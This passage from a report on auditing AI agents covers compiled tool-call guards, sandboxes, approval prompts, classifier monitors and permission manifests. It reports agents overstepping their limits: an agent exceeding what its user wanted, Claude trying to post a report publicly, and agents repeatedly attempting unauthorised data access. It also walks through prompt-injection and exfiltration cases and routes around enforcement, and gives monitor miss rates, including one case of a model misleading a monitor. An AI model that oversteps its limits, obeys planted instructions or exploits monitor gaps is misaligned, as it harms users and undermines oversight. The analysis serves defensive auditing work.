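Zwerdling and colleagues at IBM automated most of this translation. Their system produces small programs called ToolGuards, which run just before the agent uses a tool.

1. A language model reads the policy and lists the rules for each tool, along with the sentences they come from. It splits compound rules and writes examples of requests that comply and requests that don't.
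2. The model sets aside any rule that a program could not check from the tool's inputs, the conversation and the company's data. It records why, so that an expert can look at the rule later.
3. A second model turns the examples into tests, writes a guard for each rule and revises it until the tests pass or it runs out of attempts.
4. When the agent tries to use a tool, the guard checks the call. If the guard refuses, the agent receives an explanation and can change its plan.

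The automatic tests come from the same reading of the policy as the guards, so if the model misread a clause in the first step, the guard and its tests will probably share the error. The researchers therefore wrote 61 tests of their own. The best guards passed 82% of these tests on average when people had matched the rules to the tools, and 75% when a model had.

GPT-4o's matching also found only 77% of the relevant policy passages, and it did worse when the researchers added irrelevant policies to the document. The researchers point out that missing passages are the more serious problem, because an expert can delete a wrong rule more easily than notice a missing one.

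The researchers tested agents on 22 airline tasks in which the customer asks for something forbidden. An agent with the policy in its instructions but no guards succeeded in 45.0% of runs. Reminding it of the policy before every action helped very little, but adding the guards raised its success rate to 68.5%.

This test would hardly penalise a guard that refused too much, because the right response was usually to refuse. Overblocking seems to have been a problem, since in the 61 tests the guards failed more often on permitted requests than on forbidden ones, usually because the generated code broke down before finishing. The legitimate work lost this way belongs in L in the cost model.

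The product described in Langflow's *Policies (Beta)* documentation now includes ToolGuard. It generates the guards once and stores them, so it does not need to translate the policy again to run them.

### The Policy Compiler for Secure Agentic Systems

Palumbo and colleagues first released their system in February 2026 as the Policy Compiler for Secure Agentic Systems, and they call it FORGE in the October version. Its policies are written in Datalog, a logic language in which rules derive new facts from known ones. For example, a rule might derive "refuse this call" when the call is a cancellation, the agent has looked up the reservation and the reservation is not eligible.

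FORGE records every message, tool call and result, and links each one to the earlier events it may have depended on. When the agent tries to act, FORGE pauses the action, gathers facts about it and its history, and applies the rules. A rule that refuses an action overrides any rule that allows it. Because FORGE tracks dependencies, it can enforce rules such as "do not email outsiders a message that contains secrets and was influenced by untrusted text", even when the text and the secrets arrived many steps earlier.

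An action that a Datalog rule forbids never happens, provided that FORGE intercepts every route by which the agent can act and the facts it records are accurate. Code that opens a raw network connection, for example, would bypass FORGE. An auditor has to check both assumptions, much as they would look for ways around a network limit.

The researchers tested FORGE with three models on all 50 airline tasks, including those where the agent should act. Agents in both groups had the written policy in their instructions.

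| | ToolGuard | FORGE |
|---|---|---|
| Airline tasks | 22, with forbidden requests | All 50 |
| Success without enforcement | 45.0% | 74.7% |
| Success with enforcement | 68.5% | 81.5% |
| Success in every attempt | 22.7% → 50.0% (10 attempts) | 58.0% → 67.3% (4 attempts) |
| Added time per run | Not reported | 3.6 seconds |
| Added cost per run | Not reported | 0.9 cents |

An agent can follow the policy and still fail the task, so neither row of success rates measures compliance. *Before the Tool Call* (2026) cites FORGE's first version as raising policy compliance from 48% to 93%, with no violations in the runs FORGE controlled. Since there were no violations, the 93% presumably also counted something else, such as finishing the task. In a separate test in the October version, agents that searched US drug labels gained unauthorised access 40 times in 15 runs without FORGE. With FORGE,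 they still made 40 attempts, but it blocked them all.

FORGE blocked 93 tool calls in 68 of the 600 airline runs, including 42 attempts to cancel ineligible reservations. The agent still completed the task in 52 of those 68 runs. Nearly all the improvement came from tasks where FORGE blocked a call. Success on those tasks rose from 38.6% to 69.7%. On the other tasks it was 84.8% with or without FORGE. GPT-5.2 improved by 14.5 percentage points. Gemini 3.1 Pro, which rarely attempted a forbidden call, did slightly worse, probably by chance.

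Stricter policies can block much more legitimate work. The researchers also used AgentDojo, a benchmark in which attackers hide instructions in the material an agent reads. With one set of FORGE rules, the success rate of attacks fell from 14.1% to 0.9%, but the share of ordinary tasks the agent completed also fell, from 83.7% to 62.5%. With a simpler and stricter policy, the agent completed only 33.2% of ordinary tasks.

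In *How Strongly Should Task State Influence an LLM Agent?*, Zhang, Kweon and Han (2026) also found that the benefit depends on how often the agent breaks the rules. Their gate, compiled from the same airline policy, raised a large model's success rate from 39% to 54% but did not help a smaller model that rarely broke the rules. On another benchmark, where the gate had to judge whether a passage of text called for action, its mistakes made the smaller model perform worse than it did without help.

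### Rules that depend on earlier actions

Many service rules concern the order of several actions or their total. A company may require an identity check before a refund, or limit how much an agent can refund in a day. A gate can enforce both rules because they are safety properties in Schneider's sense, but it has to keep a record of earlier actions.

Amazon's cloud division, AWS, sells a gate of this kind for agents. AWS's *Policy in Amazon Bedrock AgentCore is now generally available* (2026) announced its release in March. At release, the gate used Cedar, a language for access rules, to judge each request separately. Amazon has since added Dogwood, a language for rules about sequences and totals. AWS's *Authoring Dogwood policies from natural language in Amazon Bedrock AgentCore* describes using it for rate limits, prerequisites and cumulative effects.

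In a shortened form of Dogwood's syntax, the identity rule might look like this:

```
permit issue_refund
when temporal {
    formerly within 1h verify_identity::response{
        output.customerId: context.input.customerId
    }
};
```

The gate permits a refund only if the identity tool returned a result for the same customer within the last hour. It can check this because it keeps a history of each session. For every action, it records the request, then either the tool's response or an error.

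In this version, the gate would record a response even if the identity tool correctly returned "does not match". A failed identity check could therefore unlock the refund unless the rule also requires a positive result.

An example in AWS's *Authoring temporal policies* documentation limits total transfers. It adds up the transfers from the last five minutes, including the one the agent is requesting, and refuses the request if the sum is at least 3,000. With transfers of 1,000 each, the gate allows two and refuses the third. But if the written policy allowed a total of "up to 3,000", the third transfer should go through, and the code would need "more than" instead of "at least".

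Another example limits each approval to one transfer by requiring that no transfer has succeeded since the latest approval. A cool-down rule blocks any transfer within a minute of the last successful one. AWS warns that if the cool-down rule uses "request" instead of "response", it treats each new transfer as a previous one, so the gate blocks them all.

The limits also apply only within a session, and the caller supplies the session's identifier, so a caller can reset the total by starting a new session. AWS therefore says that these limits are no defence against a determined caller. A company that wants a daily refund limit should keep the total in its own customer records, where a new session does not reset it.

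### Demanding evidence at the moment of action

Some rules depend on facts that neither the conversation nor the company's database can establish. Salfeld-Nebgen (2026) proposes in *Governing Actions, Not Agents* requiring agents to collect evidence of such facts from independent sources before taking a consequential action. Societies already control doctors this way. A doctor can think about a case however they like, but to prescribe a controlled drug they need a verified patient record, a check for dangerous interactions and a valid licence.

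An AI agent that wanted to prescribe such a drug would go through four steps:

1. The agent declares the intended prescription to a central program, the hub. The hub returns a random identifier and a list of the evidence it needs.
2. The agent contacts the patient-record system, the interaction checker and the licence registry. Each signs its answer cryptographically, together with the identifier and an expiry time.
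3. The hub checks the signatures, identifiers and expiry times and makes sure nothing is missing. It then applies a fixed rule, for example that the patient is an adult, the interaction check is clear and the licence covers this type of drug.
4. If the rule allows it, the hub issues the prescription or gives the agent a narrow permission to do so. It records the decision and the evidence in a log that reveals any later alteration.

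The agent cannot forge the evidence because it does not have the sources' signing keys, and it cannot reuse evidence from another prescription because the identifiers would not match. An auditor can recheck any decision from the log without reading the agent's reasoning.

A signature shows only that the source made the statement, and the statement may be false. A licence may be revoked between the check and the prescription, although short expiry times reduce this risk. An agent could also pursue a harmful aim through steps that are each properly documented. Salfeld-Nebgen acknowledges all these problems and has so far built a proof of concept.

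A clinic could sign a statement that a passenger is unfit to fly, which would supply the missing fact in the airline's cancellation clause. But collecting evidence takes time and engineering work on every action. For a $200 ticket, this might easily cost more than the false claims it prevents, whereas for a controlled drug it could well be worthwhile.

### Checking the translation

The main objection to compiled policies is that auditors must check the translation instead of the agent's behaviour. Palumbo and colleagues accept this. Their guarantee covers only the Datalog rules, and they warn that a language model translating a policy may omit a clause, invent a rule or get a condition wrong.

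SASY's *Tau2 Airline Benchmark* shows how this can happen. SASY, which also enforces Datalog policies, had Claude Opus 4.7 translate the airline policy ten times, five times from the original text and five from a paraphrase. It then tested the translations on five tasks in which the agent should refuse. Nine of the ten had the same mistake about cancellations.

In one task, a customer wants to cancel a basic economy ticket but also holds an unrelated business-class reservation. The policy lets business-class passengers cancel, and the faulty translations expressed this as

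allow cancel(r) if there is some reservation s that the agent has looked up with cabin(s) = business

when they should have written

allow cancel(r) if cabin(r) = business

Once the agent had seen the business-class reservation, the faulty rule allowed it to cancel the basic economy ticket as well. The two rules give the same result for every customer with only one reservation, so a reviewer could run hundreds of simple tests without noticing the mistake. One test with two reservations would reveal it, but only if someone thought to include that case.

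The agent handled 68% of the runs correctly with only the written policy in its instructions. The translations of the original text raised this to 78% on average, and those of the paraphrase to 84%. A hand-tuned Datalog policy reached 100%, as did a strong AI judge that read the conversation before each tool call. A weaker judge scored 68% to 72%. Each perfect score comes from 25 runs, and a gate that refused every request would also have scored 100%.

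Software can help with the audit. Palumbo and colleagues recommend checking that every requirement has at least one rule and that every rule has a basis in the policy. They also use automatic analysis to find contradictions and redundant rules. AWS checks its generated policies against the tools' definitions and applies automated reasoning to them. These methods catch many errors, but they can miss a rule that is consistent and plausible but wrong, such as the one about business class.

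Rules can also be missing from the coded version of a policy. The airline policy allows only one tool call at a time, which a machine could easily check. Palumbo and colleagues' Datalog policy leaves this rule out, and the benchmark does not score whether agents follow it. The agents made several calls at once in about a third of the turns in which they used tools, with or without FORGE.

The airline policy is convenient to compile into code because it fits in one file. According to the UK government documentation, the policy in the benchmark's newer banking part is a collection of documents that the agent has to search. Anyone compiling it would first have to find every passage that applies to each tool.

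### Clauses that do not compile

*LEANGUARD* (2026) compiled the benchmark's retail, airline and telecom policies into Lean, a language for computer-checked proofs. A language model drafted the rules and people corrected them. The 45 rules take up 583 lines, short enough for a person to read. But they cover only the part of each policy that a program can enforce at a tool call, and two of them are stricter than the original text.

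Most service policies also contain clauses like these, for which code can enforce at best a rough substitute:

| Clause | Why it does not compile | What code could check |
|---|---|---|
| "Do not mislead" | A true statement can mislead because of what it omits or what the customer already believes | Whether a quoted price matches the database |
| "Be considerate" | It depends on tone and on the customer's circumstances, and reasonable people disagree | Whether a reply contains words from a list of insults |
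| "Help customers who are entitled to it" | The violation is a failure to act, so there is no tool call to refuse | Whether an eligible request ended without action, once the conversation is over |
| "Make exceptions only for serious reasons" | Someone has to weigh the reason | Whether the reason is on an approved list |

A gate on tool calls doesn't help enforce the first two clauses, since an agent can mislead or insult a customer without using a tool. The company could put a gate on outgoing messages, but it would still need a way to determine what counts as misleading. *From Alignment to Access Control* notes that some policies cannot be enforced deterministically and need a model's judgement.

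In FORGE, a Datalog rule can use a language model to answer such a question. In one demonstration, a personal assistant was asked whether its user was free for a meeting. Its first answer mentioned medical appointments and stress about work. A model judged that this revealed private reasons, FORGE blocked the answer, and the assistant's second attempt gave only times. The rule looks like the others in the policy, but it depends on a model that can miss private details, and the researchers note that each miss would be a privacy breach. An auditor would have to measure this model's error rates, as with any other reviewer.

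### The one-time audit against reviewing every conversation

Suppose an airline has 365,000 conversations a year and a policy with 45 rules that can be compiled into code. Suppose also that five rules change every month, and that an expert paid $150 an hour needs an hour to check and test each rule. Checking the code would then cost $6,750 at first and $9,000 for the year's changes. Running the gate would add about $730 a year if it added 0.2 cents to the cost of each conversation, as it did in FORGE's airline runs with GPT-5.2.

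| Way of checking the 45 rules | Cost in the first year |
|---|---|
| Compile them and check the code | About $16,500 |
| Have an AI verifier check the agent's actions, at 1.1 cents per conversation | About $4,000 |
| Review every conversation at $0.60 | $219,000 |

PolicyGuard's verifier added 1.1 cents to the cost of each airline run. The comparison leaves out the cost of building each system and the legitimate requests each one blocks. Compiling is far cheaper than a full review, but the verifier is even cheaper, so the choice between compiling and the verifier depends on what the verifier misses.

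If each missed violation costs the airline $100, the verifier stops being cheaper once it misses about 125 more violations a year than the code does. In FORGE's tests, agents attempted something forbidden in 11% of airline runs, but many of the tasks were designed to provoke violations. If agents serving real customers did so in 1% of conversations, there would be 3,650 attempts a year. If the code caught them all, the verifier would have to catch nearly 97% to remain cheaper.

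The compiled rules also remain valid when the airline switches to a new model, as long as its policy and tools stay the same. The airline has to check again whether the new model's replies are considerate, which it can do with a random sample of conversations.

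## Coding agents: approval prompts and sandboxes

The airline's agent had 14 tools, so its company could write rules for each one. A coding agent usually has a tool that runs any command a programmer could type, and no list of rules covers everything the agent might do with it. Many products therefore show the user each command and ask for permission. This lets the user audit each action before it happens, but it requires their attention.

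Suppose a developer sees 100 approval prompts a day and needs ten seconds to read each one properly. At $72 an hour, each reading costs 20 cents, or $5,000 per developer over a year of 250 working days. The developer can avoid nearly all of this cost by clicking "approve" without reading, and the approval log will look the same.

### Asking first or setting limits

Anthropic's *Beyond permission prompts* (2025) describes how its coding agent, Claude Code, originally worked. By default the agent could only read, and it asked before changing a file or running a command, except for a few commands that a program could recognise as safe, such as `echo`, which prints text. Anthropic was already worried about approval fatigue, in which people asked to approve things constantly stop paying attention to what they approve.

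It responded with a sandbox that has two limits. Commands can change files only inside the project's folder, and they can reach the internet only through a relay program outside the sandbox, which checks each address against a list. The operating system enforces these limits on the command and any program it starts. The user gets a prompt only when the agent tries to go beyond the limits.

Each limit depends on the other. Without the network limit, a hijacked agent could send out the user's login keys, and without the file limit, it could escape the sandbox and reach the network.

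The sandbox cut permission prompts by 84%, according to Anthropic's *How we contain Claude across products*. In the example above, the developer would see 16 prompts a day instead of 100, and reading them all carefully would cost $800 a year.

### What developers report about their own approvals

In *From Delegation to Action Approval*, Wu, Wermke and colleagues (2026) surveyed 203 users of coding agents in August and September. They recruited through social media, referrals and Prolific, a platform for paid research participants. They received 583 submissions and discarded nearly two-thirds, mostly because people had finished suspiciously fast.

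The respondents rated how often they approved seven types of action without close review. For at least one type, 64% answered "often" or "very often". By type, the share ranged from 21% for reading passwords and other sensitive files to 36% for using the internet or connected tools. Only 20% logged or audited what their agents did, so many of the others may have no record to check later.

People who carefully reviewed most or all of the agent's code were not clearly more careful about its actions. Of this group, 61% often approved at least one type of action without close review, compared with 67% of the rest, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Code review may be easier because the reviewer can reread finished text, whereas approving a command requires predicting what it will do.

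Knowing about the risks didn't seem to help either. Among respondents who were aware of a security or privacy problem involving agents, 70% often approved without close review, compared with 43% of the others. The gap remained after the researchers adjusted for how long and how often people had used agents. The survey doesn't show why, but it gives little reason to expect warnings to make developers read prompts.

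These are self-reports from volunteers, who may misremember or prefer not to admit carelessness. Wu and colleagues did not measure how many prompts people saw or ask about lists of pre-approved commands. They also point out that approving a familiar, low-risk command without close review can be reasonable. The 64% therefore describes a habit, and the share of dangerous commands these developers let through could be much higher or lower.

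Participants in a 2026 interview and survey study gave time pressure, fatigue and information overload as reasons for giving up on review. The study, *Let the Agent Do It?*, warns that repeated approval may reflect habit or a need to keep work moving rather than growing trust in the agent.

### What people catch

Claude Code users approve 97% of permission prompts, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). That rate alone is weak evidence of how carefully they review commands, because a perfect reviewer would approve 99.9% if one command in a thousand were dangerous. Users also reject 39% of the plans Claude presents for approval, which is more informative, though they may reject a plan simply because they prefer a different one.

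To test whether people notice dangerous commands in approval prompts, Anthropic had a research vendor hire 1,053 professional testers for a coding study, without telling them which behaviour it was measuring. At some point in each session, the vendor replaced the text of one approval prompt with a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers (13.6%) refused it. Testers caught about 17% of the commands that came early in a session but about 5% of those that came after 50 or more prompts.

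Auto mode, which uses an AI model to check each action the agent proposes, blocked 937 of the same 1,053 commands (89.0%). The testers stopped only six commands that auto mode would have allowed, so using both would have raised the catch rate to 89.6%.

Anthropic published these results to justify making auto mode the default. The testers also had less to lose than developers working on their own systems, who might have read more carefully. But the testers missed more than four in five dangerous commands even early in a session, so a sandbox that cuts the number of prompts probably won't make people good reviewers. A sandbox helps mostly by limiting the harm a missed command can do.

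*Habituation at the Gate* (2026) found a similar drift among people who review code changes written by agents. Of the reviewers whose approval rate moved by at least five percentage points over time, 65% approved more often and 35% less often. The effort they put into comments suggested that habit explained the drift better than well-founded trust did.

*Oversight Has a Capacity* (2026) concludes that a guard which refers five actions a day to a person may be safer than one which refers 500, because the reviewer will actually read the five. But choosing those five is difficult. People who labelled 125 agent actions as risky or not agreed only moderately, scoring 0.52 on a scale where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement. A reviewer's miss rate therefore depends partly on who decided which actions counted as dangerous.

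### A classifier in place of the user

Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* explains how the replacement works. The agent can read files, and edit files within the project, without a check. Most other actions, including shell commands, go to a classifier, a model that allows or blocks each one. Its first stage is quick and errs on the side of blocking. If that stage flags an action, a second stage reasons about the same material before deciding whether to block it.

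The classifier receives the user's messages and the agent's actions but not the agent's explanations, so those explanations cannot mislead it. The offline monitor described earlier lacked this protection and accepted Mythos 5's claims that Mythos 5 was in a simulated environment.

On 10,000 real actions by agents at Anthropic, the first stage alone would have wrongly blocked 8.5%, and the second stage reduced this to 0.4%. But the second stage also raised the miss rate from 6.6% to 17% on 52 real cases in which an agent had gone beyond what its user wanted. With so few cases, the true miss rate with both stages could plausibly be anywhere from 9% to 30%.

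In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the classifier had detected the danger but was wrong about whether the user had consented. A user who writes "Clean up the PR" (a pull request, or proposed code change) probably hasn't agreed to let the agent overwrite the project's shared history. Judging consent is the same kind of task as deciding what counts as sharing customer data "improperly", and the classifier has to do it in a few seconds.

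Auto mode's measured miss rate depends heavily on the test.

| Test of auto mode | Who ran it | Miss rate |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 artificial attempts to leak data | Anthropic | 5.7% |
| Artificial attacks inserted into real coding runs | Apollo Research, with Anthropic | 7%, after improvements |
| 1,053 clearly dangerous commands | A research vendor, for Anthropic | 11% |
| 52 real actions that went too far | Anthropic | 17% |
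| 128 deliberately ambiguous scenarios | Outside researchers | 81% |

The last result comes from Machine Heart's *Can Claude Code's Auto Mode Replace Human Review?*. Many of the risky changes in that test were edits to files inside the project, which never reach the classifier. Ambiguous cases are also harder than typical ones, so 81%, like 5.7%, is not an estimate of everyday performance. To find its own miss rate, a company has to test the classifier on the kinds of action its agents take.

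False alarms do little harm because a blocked agent usually tries another way. At a 0.4% false alarm rate, an agent that takes 200 checked actions in a session has a 55% chance of at least one wrongful block. After three blocks in a row or 20 in a session, Claude Code goes back to asking the user. Anthropic also stopped charging most subscribers for the classifier's computing, so they pay almost nothing for a review.

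Retrying carries its own risk because the agent may try a dangerous alternative. In one case at Anthropic, a report failed to upload to an internal drive, and Claude tried to publish it on a public code-sharing site instead. Auto mode blocked the publication, but only after classifying it as dangerous. A network limit that allowed access only to the internal drive would have blocked it without needing to assess the danger.

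The classifier also offers little protection when the user asks for the harmful action. In an exercise in February 2026, a researcher at Anthropic tricked a colleague into pasting a prompt that looked like routine setup instructions. The prompt also told Claude to read the colleague's cloud credentials and send them to an outside address, and Claude did so in 24 of 25 attempts. Anthropic concluded that only limits on file and network access would have prevented this, because the instruction came from the user.

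According to *How Agents Ask for Permission* (2026), commercial agents often offer a model reviewer as the only alternative to constant prompts, and users may have little control over its decisions.

### Azure SRE Agent: moving control into the runtime

Microsoft's Azure SRE Agent diagnoses and repairs faults in companies' cloud systems. SRE stands for site reliability engineering, the work of keeping such systems running. In *If you want a secure AI agent, start restricting its environment*, Mehta and Agarwal (2026) describe what their team at Microsoft learned from running the agent in production for a year.

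The team gave the agent narrow permissions and short-lived credentials, and required human approval for actions that change anything. These measures helped, but if every meaningful action needs approval, they write, "the human is still operating the system one click at a time". They therefore moved control into the runtime, the software around the model that carries out its actions, so that the agent could safely do more by itself. They still think humans should review irreversible actions with serious consequences.

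Mehta and Agarwal assume that the agent will eventually do the wrong thing, either by mistake or because an attacker has planted instructions in a log file it reads. So they don't rely on controls that the agent can inspect or influence, since it might be able to bypass them with a single tool call.

This can simplify an audit when the agent works in another company's cloud. Microsoft gives the agent read-only access to Google Cloud by default. A customer can switch a connection to write access, but Google Cloud's own access rules still limit what the agent can do. An auditor can check those rules without reading any of the agent's runs, and can look up the agent's actions in Google Cloud's audit logs.

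The customer has to choose suitable settings, however. Microsoft offers three network modes for the agent and recommends the most controlled one for production use in large companies, partly because it provides a full record of outgoing traffic. The default is "unrestricted", which Microsoft recommends only for short-term development or testing without sensitive data.

In an example from Microsoft, an agent repaired two faults with "just approval clicks" from people. In one, a web application could not reach its database because public access to the database was off. The agent turned public access back on and added a firewall rule. That may have been the right repair, but public access could also have been off for a good reason, and a tired reviewer might not check. A fixed ban on exposing databases would not depend on the reviewer's attention, but it would have left the application down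 until a person found another solution.

### Settings that are present but not enforced

A company with hundreds of developers can set limits on GitHub's coding agent, Copilot, across all their machines by writing them in one central file. GitHub's *Enterprise managed-settings.json is generally available* (2026) explains that Copilot fetches the file whenever a user signs in, refreshes it every hour and gives it priority over the user's own settings. In June, GitHub's *Enterprise-managed settings now support bypass permission controls* (2026) announced a setting for this file that prevents users from turning off approval prompts.

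Such a file can exist without having any effect. On 25 September 2026 GitHub released a validator for it, because malformed files and unsupported settings "can prevent policies from being enforced". The consultancy Convective's *Is Your AI Agent Sandbox Enforced?* quotes GitHub's announcement and suggests checks beyond validation.

The June setting, for example, is named `disableBypassPermissionsMode`. If an administrator leaves out the final "s" in "Permissions", the file is still correctly formatted, but Copilot doesn't support the misspelled setting. Someone who opened the file to confirm that the company requires approval prompts could easily miss the mistake.

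An auditor needs to make three separate checks:

| What to establish | How | What could still be wrong |
|---|---|---|
| The file is valid | Run a validator | The agent never received the file |
| The setting is loaded | Start a new session and look at the rules the agent has loaded | The setting does not cover every route |
| The agent cannot do what the setting forbids | Have it try to read a denied folder, reach a blocked address and use a forbidden credential | There is a route that nobody tried |

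The second check can fail if a developer uses a program that doesn't apply the file. GitHub calls any such program a gap in the policy, and in July it extended the settings to two more of its products. After a change to the settings, a developer who is already signed in may also work under the old ones for up to an hour.

Even a loaded setting may cover less than its name suggests. Copilot's settings include lists of allowed and denied tool servers, programs that give an agent extra tools. GitHub notes that these lists do not apply to servers defined in a repository's custom agent profiles. A tester would see Copilot refuse to start a denied server from the user's settings, but the same server might start from a custom profile unless a firewall blocked an address it needed.

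A sandbox can also be missing from the machine. On Linux, Claude Code needs separate software packages to isolate its commands. According to Claude Almanac, a guide to Anthropic's products, an organisation must change a setting to make a missing sandbox a hard failure. Copilot's local sandbox stops with an error if it cannot run, according to Convective, but it doesn't cover cloud sessions or remote machines. The auditor should therefore include a machine on which the sandbox cannot start, to see whether the agent runs anyway.

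Settings can also take effect too early. Claude Code used to read a project's settings before asking whether the user trusted the project's folder. An attacker could put a command in those settings that would run as soon as a developer opened the project. Anthropic fixed this by making Claude Code wait for the user's answer before reading the settings.

All these checks are cheap to run once someone has written them. If a company tries 20 forbidden actions in each of four programs, at ten cents an attempt, one round costs $8, regardless of how many commands the agents run afterwards. Convective recommends repeating the attempts after every change, because a rule can stop applying without anyone noticing when the vendor updates the tool. In the cost model, M therefore has to include the vendor's updates as well as the company's own changes.

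### Blocked work and pressure to widen access

Anthropic calls sandboxing "safe but high-maintenance". Someone has to configure each new capability, and work that needs access to the network or the rest of the computer cannot be done within the sandbox's limits. The configuration effort and the lost work are counted in S′, M·k and L.

Developers can also avoid the inconvenience by loosening the limits. In June 2026, about half of the active users of Claude Code's command-line version had written a rule that let some shell commands run without a prompt. Many of these rules allowed every Python command, for example, which in practice allows almost anything. A quarter of interactive sessions began with permission prompts switched off altogether. An auditor who read only the product's default policy would wrongly conclude that people were approving these actions.

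Auto mode ignores such broad rules while it is on, which removes one way around the check. The company Gusto adopted it because prompts were pushing engineers towards skipping permission checks entirely. Auto mode has since blocked something in about 10% of Gusto's sessions. Anthropic takes this as evidence that auto mode is useful and doesn't slow down legitimate work, but the figure does not separate dangerous blocked actions from harmless ones.

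Some access has to stay open for the product to work, and attackers can use it. Claude Cowork, Anthropic's agent for office work, runs code in a virtual machine that could reach only approved addresses, including Anthropic's own. Outside researchers showed that instructions in a malicious file could get Claude to upload the user's documents to Anthropic's servers under the attacker's account. The network limit let the files through because those servers were approved. An auditor who tested only forbidden addresses would have missed the problem.

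Anthropic now checks which account each request belongs to as well as its destination. This rule is more precise but depends on more custom software, and Anthropic observes that its own custom proxy failed while widely used isolation software worked. The auditor therefore has more custom software to examine, and that is the part of the system most likely to have faults.

Isolation can also make monitoring harder. Many companies run security software that checks for suspicious activity on employees' computers, but it could not monitor activity inside Cowork's virtual machine. Anthropic lets administrators retrieve event logs afterwards, but acknowledges that this is not the same as live monitoring. A company that requires live monitoring might have to give up some isolation or do without the product.

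Exceptions make the configuration harder to follow. Since August, GitHub administrators have been able to let individual teams override some Copilot settings. If a developer belongs to several teams, Copilot uses the least restrictive value any of them has chosen. Adding someone to a team can therefore let their agent do more without anyone editing a settings file, so an auditor also has to check changes in team membership.

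## Permission manifests for tool servers and websites

GitHub's lists of allowed tool servers control which programs can give Copilot extra tools, but not what those programs can do once they run. Agents usually connect to tool servers through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), which Anthropic introduced in November 2024. The agent requests a server's list of tools, which gives each tool's name, a plain-language description and the inputs it accepts. The language model picks a tool, the agent's software sends the request, and the server does the work and returns the result. In July 2026, the Model Context Protocol (2026) blog reported that MCP's main software kits were being downloaded close to half a billion times a month.

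MCP standardises the messages between agents and tool servers but leaves safety largely to the developers of both. Many servers run on the user's own computer with the user's full access. One malicious server looks like an ordinary Google Maps tool, but its code assembles a different internet address from a list of numbers and sends requests there.

A permission manifest, a machine-readable file that lists what an agent or tool may access, could prevent this if a program enforces it. A maps tool, for example, needs to reach Google's maps service and hardly anything else. An auditor could then check a short file and the program that enforces it, which is much less work than reading every server's code.

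### AgentBound

Bühler, Biagiola and colleagues (2026), in *AgentBound*, describe such a system for MCP servers. They derived its vocabulary from the permissions in Android and macOS, and it has 18 capabilities in five categories:

| Category | Capabilities |
|---|---|
| Files | Read, write, delete |
| System | Read or set environment variables, run commands, manage processes |
| Network | Outgoing connections, incoming connections, Bluetooth |
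| Peripherals | Camera, microphone, speaker, screen capture |
| Other | Location, notifications, reading or writing the clipboard |

The manifest contains a short description of the server and the capabilities it needs. AgentBound denies everything else by default:

1. The server starts with no permissions.
2. The user approves specific permissions within the listed capabilities. "Read files" becomes one folder, for example, and "outgoing connections" becomes one web address.
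3. A program called AgentBox runs the server in a container, an isolated environment that contains only the approved folders and variables and blocks all other addresses.
4. If the agent asks for a permission that the manifest doesn't cover, AgentBox stops the execution.

AgentBox installs the server's software before it closes the network, so an auditor should also check what the installation can do.

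Language models can write the manifests. One model drafts five versions from the server's code and documentation, and a second model merges them. Bühler and colleagues did this for 296 popular servers in each of two vocabularies, at a total cost of $99.25, or about 17 cents per manifest. Two of the researchers also wrote 48 manifests by hand, which took about 20 minutes each, or $24 per manifest at the developer rate of $72 an hour assumed earlier.

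The researchers sent 96 generated manifests to the servers' developers. Seventeen developers accepted their manifest, four rejected it, four were still discussing it and 71 did not reply. The reported accuracy of 80.9% is therefore 17 out of 21 verdicts, and the true figure could plausibly be from 60% to 92%.

The generated manifests agreed with the handwritten ones on 787 of 816 yes-or-no choices (96.4%). This rate is less impressive than it sounds because most servers need only a few capabilities, so "no" is usually an easy answer. Only 28 of the 48 manifests matched completely.

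Most of the differences were capabilities the generator had left out. In a deny-by-default system, leaving out a capability is a safer mistake than leaving a clause out of IBM's airline guards, because part of the server stops working and somebody reports it.

AgentBox blocked nine attacks, including the one using the maps server's hidden address, but five others got through. In one, the description of a server that tells the time contained instructions for the model to redirect cryptocurrency transfers made with a different server's tool. The transfers still went through a permitted service, so AgentBox did not block them. Another attack exploited a flaw in a server's database queries, and AgentBox had to allow database access because the server needed it.

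The researchers had written or checked the manifests used in these tests. An attacker who publishes a malicious server could also write its manifest and request whatever permissions the attack needs, leaving the user's approval as the main obstacle.

Enforcement adds very little time to each run. AgentBox added 0.6 milliseconds to the average operation on a Mac and 0.3 milliseconds on Linux, plus up to about 0.4 seconds when a server started. The guarantee depends on the container software, which could have an unknown flaw, as OpenAI's sandbox did.

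### Manifests that websites publish for agents

AgentBound's manifest comes with the tool, and the user's machine enforces it. In *Permission Manifests for Web Agents*, Marro, Chan and colleagues (2026) propose that website owners publish a file for visiting agents, `agent-permissions.json`, at a standard address on their sites. The idea comes from robots.txt, a file that websites have used since 1994 to ask search engines not to visit certain pages.

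The file can contain resource rules and action guidelines. Resource rules apply to particular parts of a page. For example, one might let an agent click "Post" at most ten times an hour, or require it to ask a person before following a link. Action guidelines are behavioural rules, such as "You must not impersonate an admin".

The agent's software is supposed to read the file. The program that controls the agent's browser can compare each proposed click with the resource rules and block any that they forbid. The action guidelines go into the model's prompt and may or may not influence the model. Marro and colleagues have written a library that supports both.

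The manifest can't stop an agent whose software ignores it. Marro and colleagues call it "non-enforceable by design", because many small websites could not run an enforcement system. A site can separately block agents that break its rules, which would give companies a reason to comply. Robots.txt is also voluntary, and the major search engines follow it, but programs that collect as much data as possible often don't.

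Such a file might have prevented Claude Haiku 4.5's false murder tip. It would have needed only one resource rule, forbidding agents to submit the witness form, but the police would have had to publish it and Anthropic's browser software would have had to check it.

Checking that the file exists is very cheap, because a script only has to request one address per site and confirm that the contents have the right format. At a hundredth of a cent per request, checking a million sites would cost $100.

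Checking whether agents obey is much harder, especially for the website's owner, who sees only the requests that reach the site. The owner can count how often an account posts, but an agent with ten accounts may look like ten visitors. The owner can't see whether a person approved a click, and someone has to read the messages to tell whether an agent impersonated an admin.

The company that runs the agent is better placed to check compliance, because it can build a test page with a forbidden button, see whether the browser software refuses to click it, and repeat the test after each update. Checking compliance with the action guidelines would still require a review of what the agent did.

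### Four lists for one email tool

A company's agent might summarise an inbox using an email tool that is labelled read-only. In the Model Context Protocol (MCP), the tool's developer can set this label, called `readOnlyHint`. A March post on the MCP blog (Model Context Protocol, 2026) warns that such labels are only hints, because a server labelled read-only can still delete files.

AgentBound could not enforce this declaration because it classes both reading and sending mail as outgoing connections. The limit has to be enforced by a system that distinguishes the two, such as the mail provider, which checks the login token the company gave the tool.

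An auditor can draw up four lists of permissions:

| Permissions | Where the auditor finds them | In this example |
|---|---|---|
| Declared | The tool's manifest or label | Read |
| Granted | The login token's settings | Read, send, delete |
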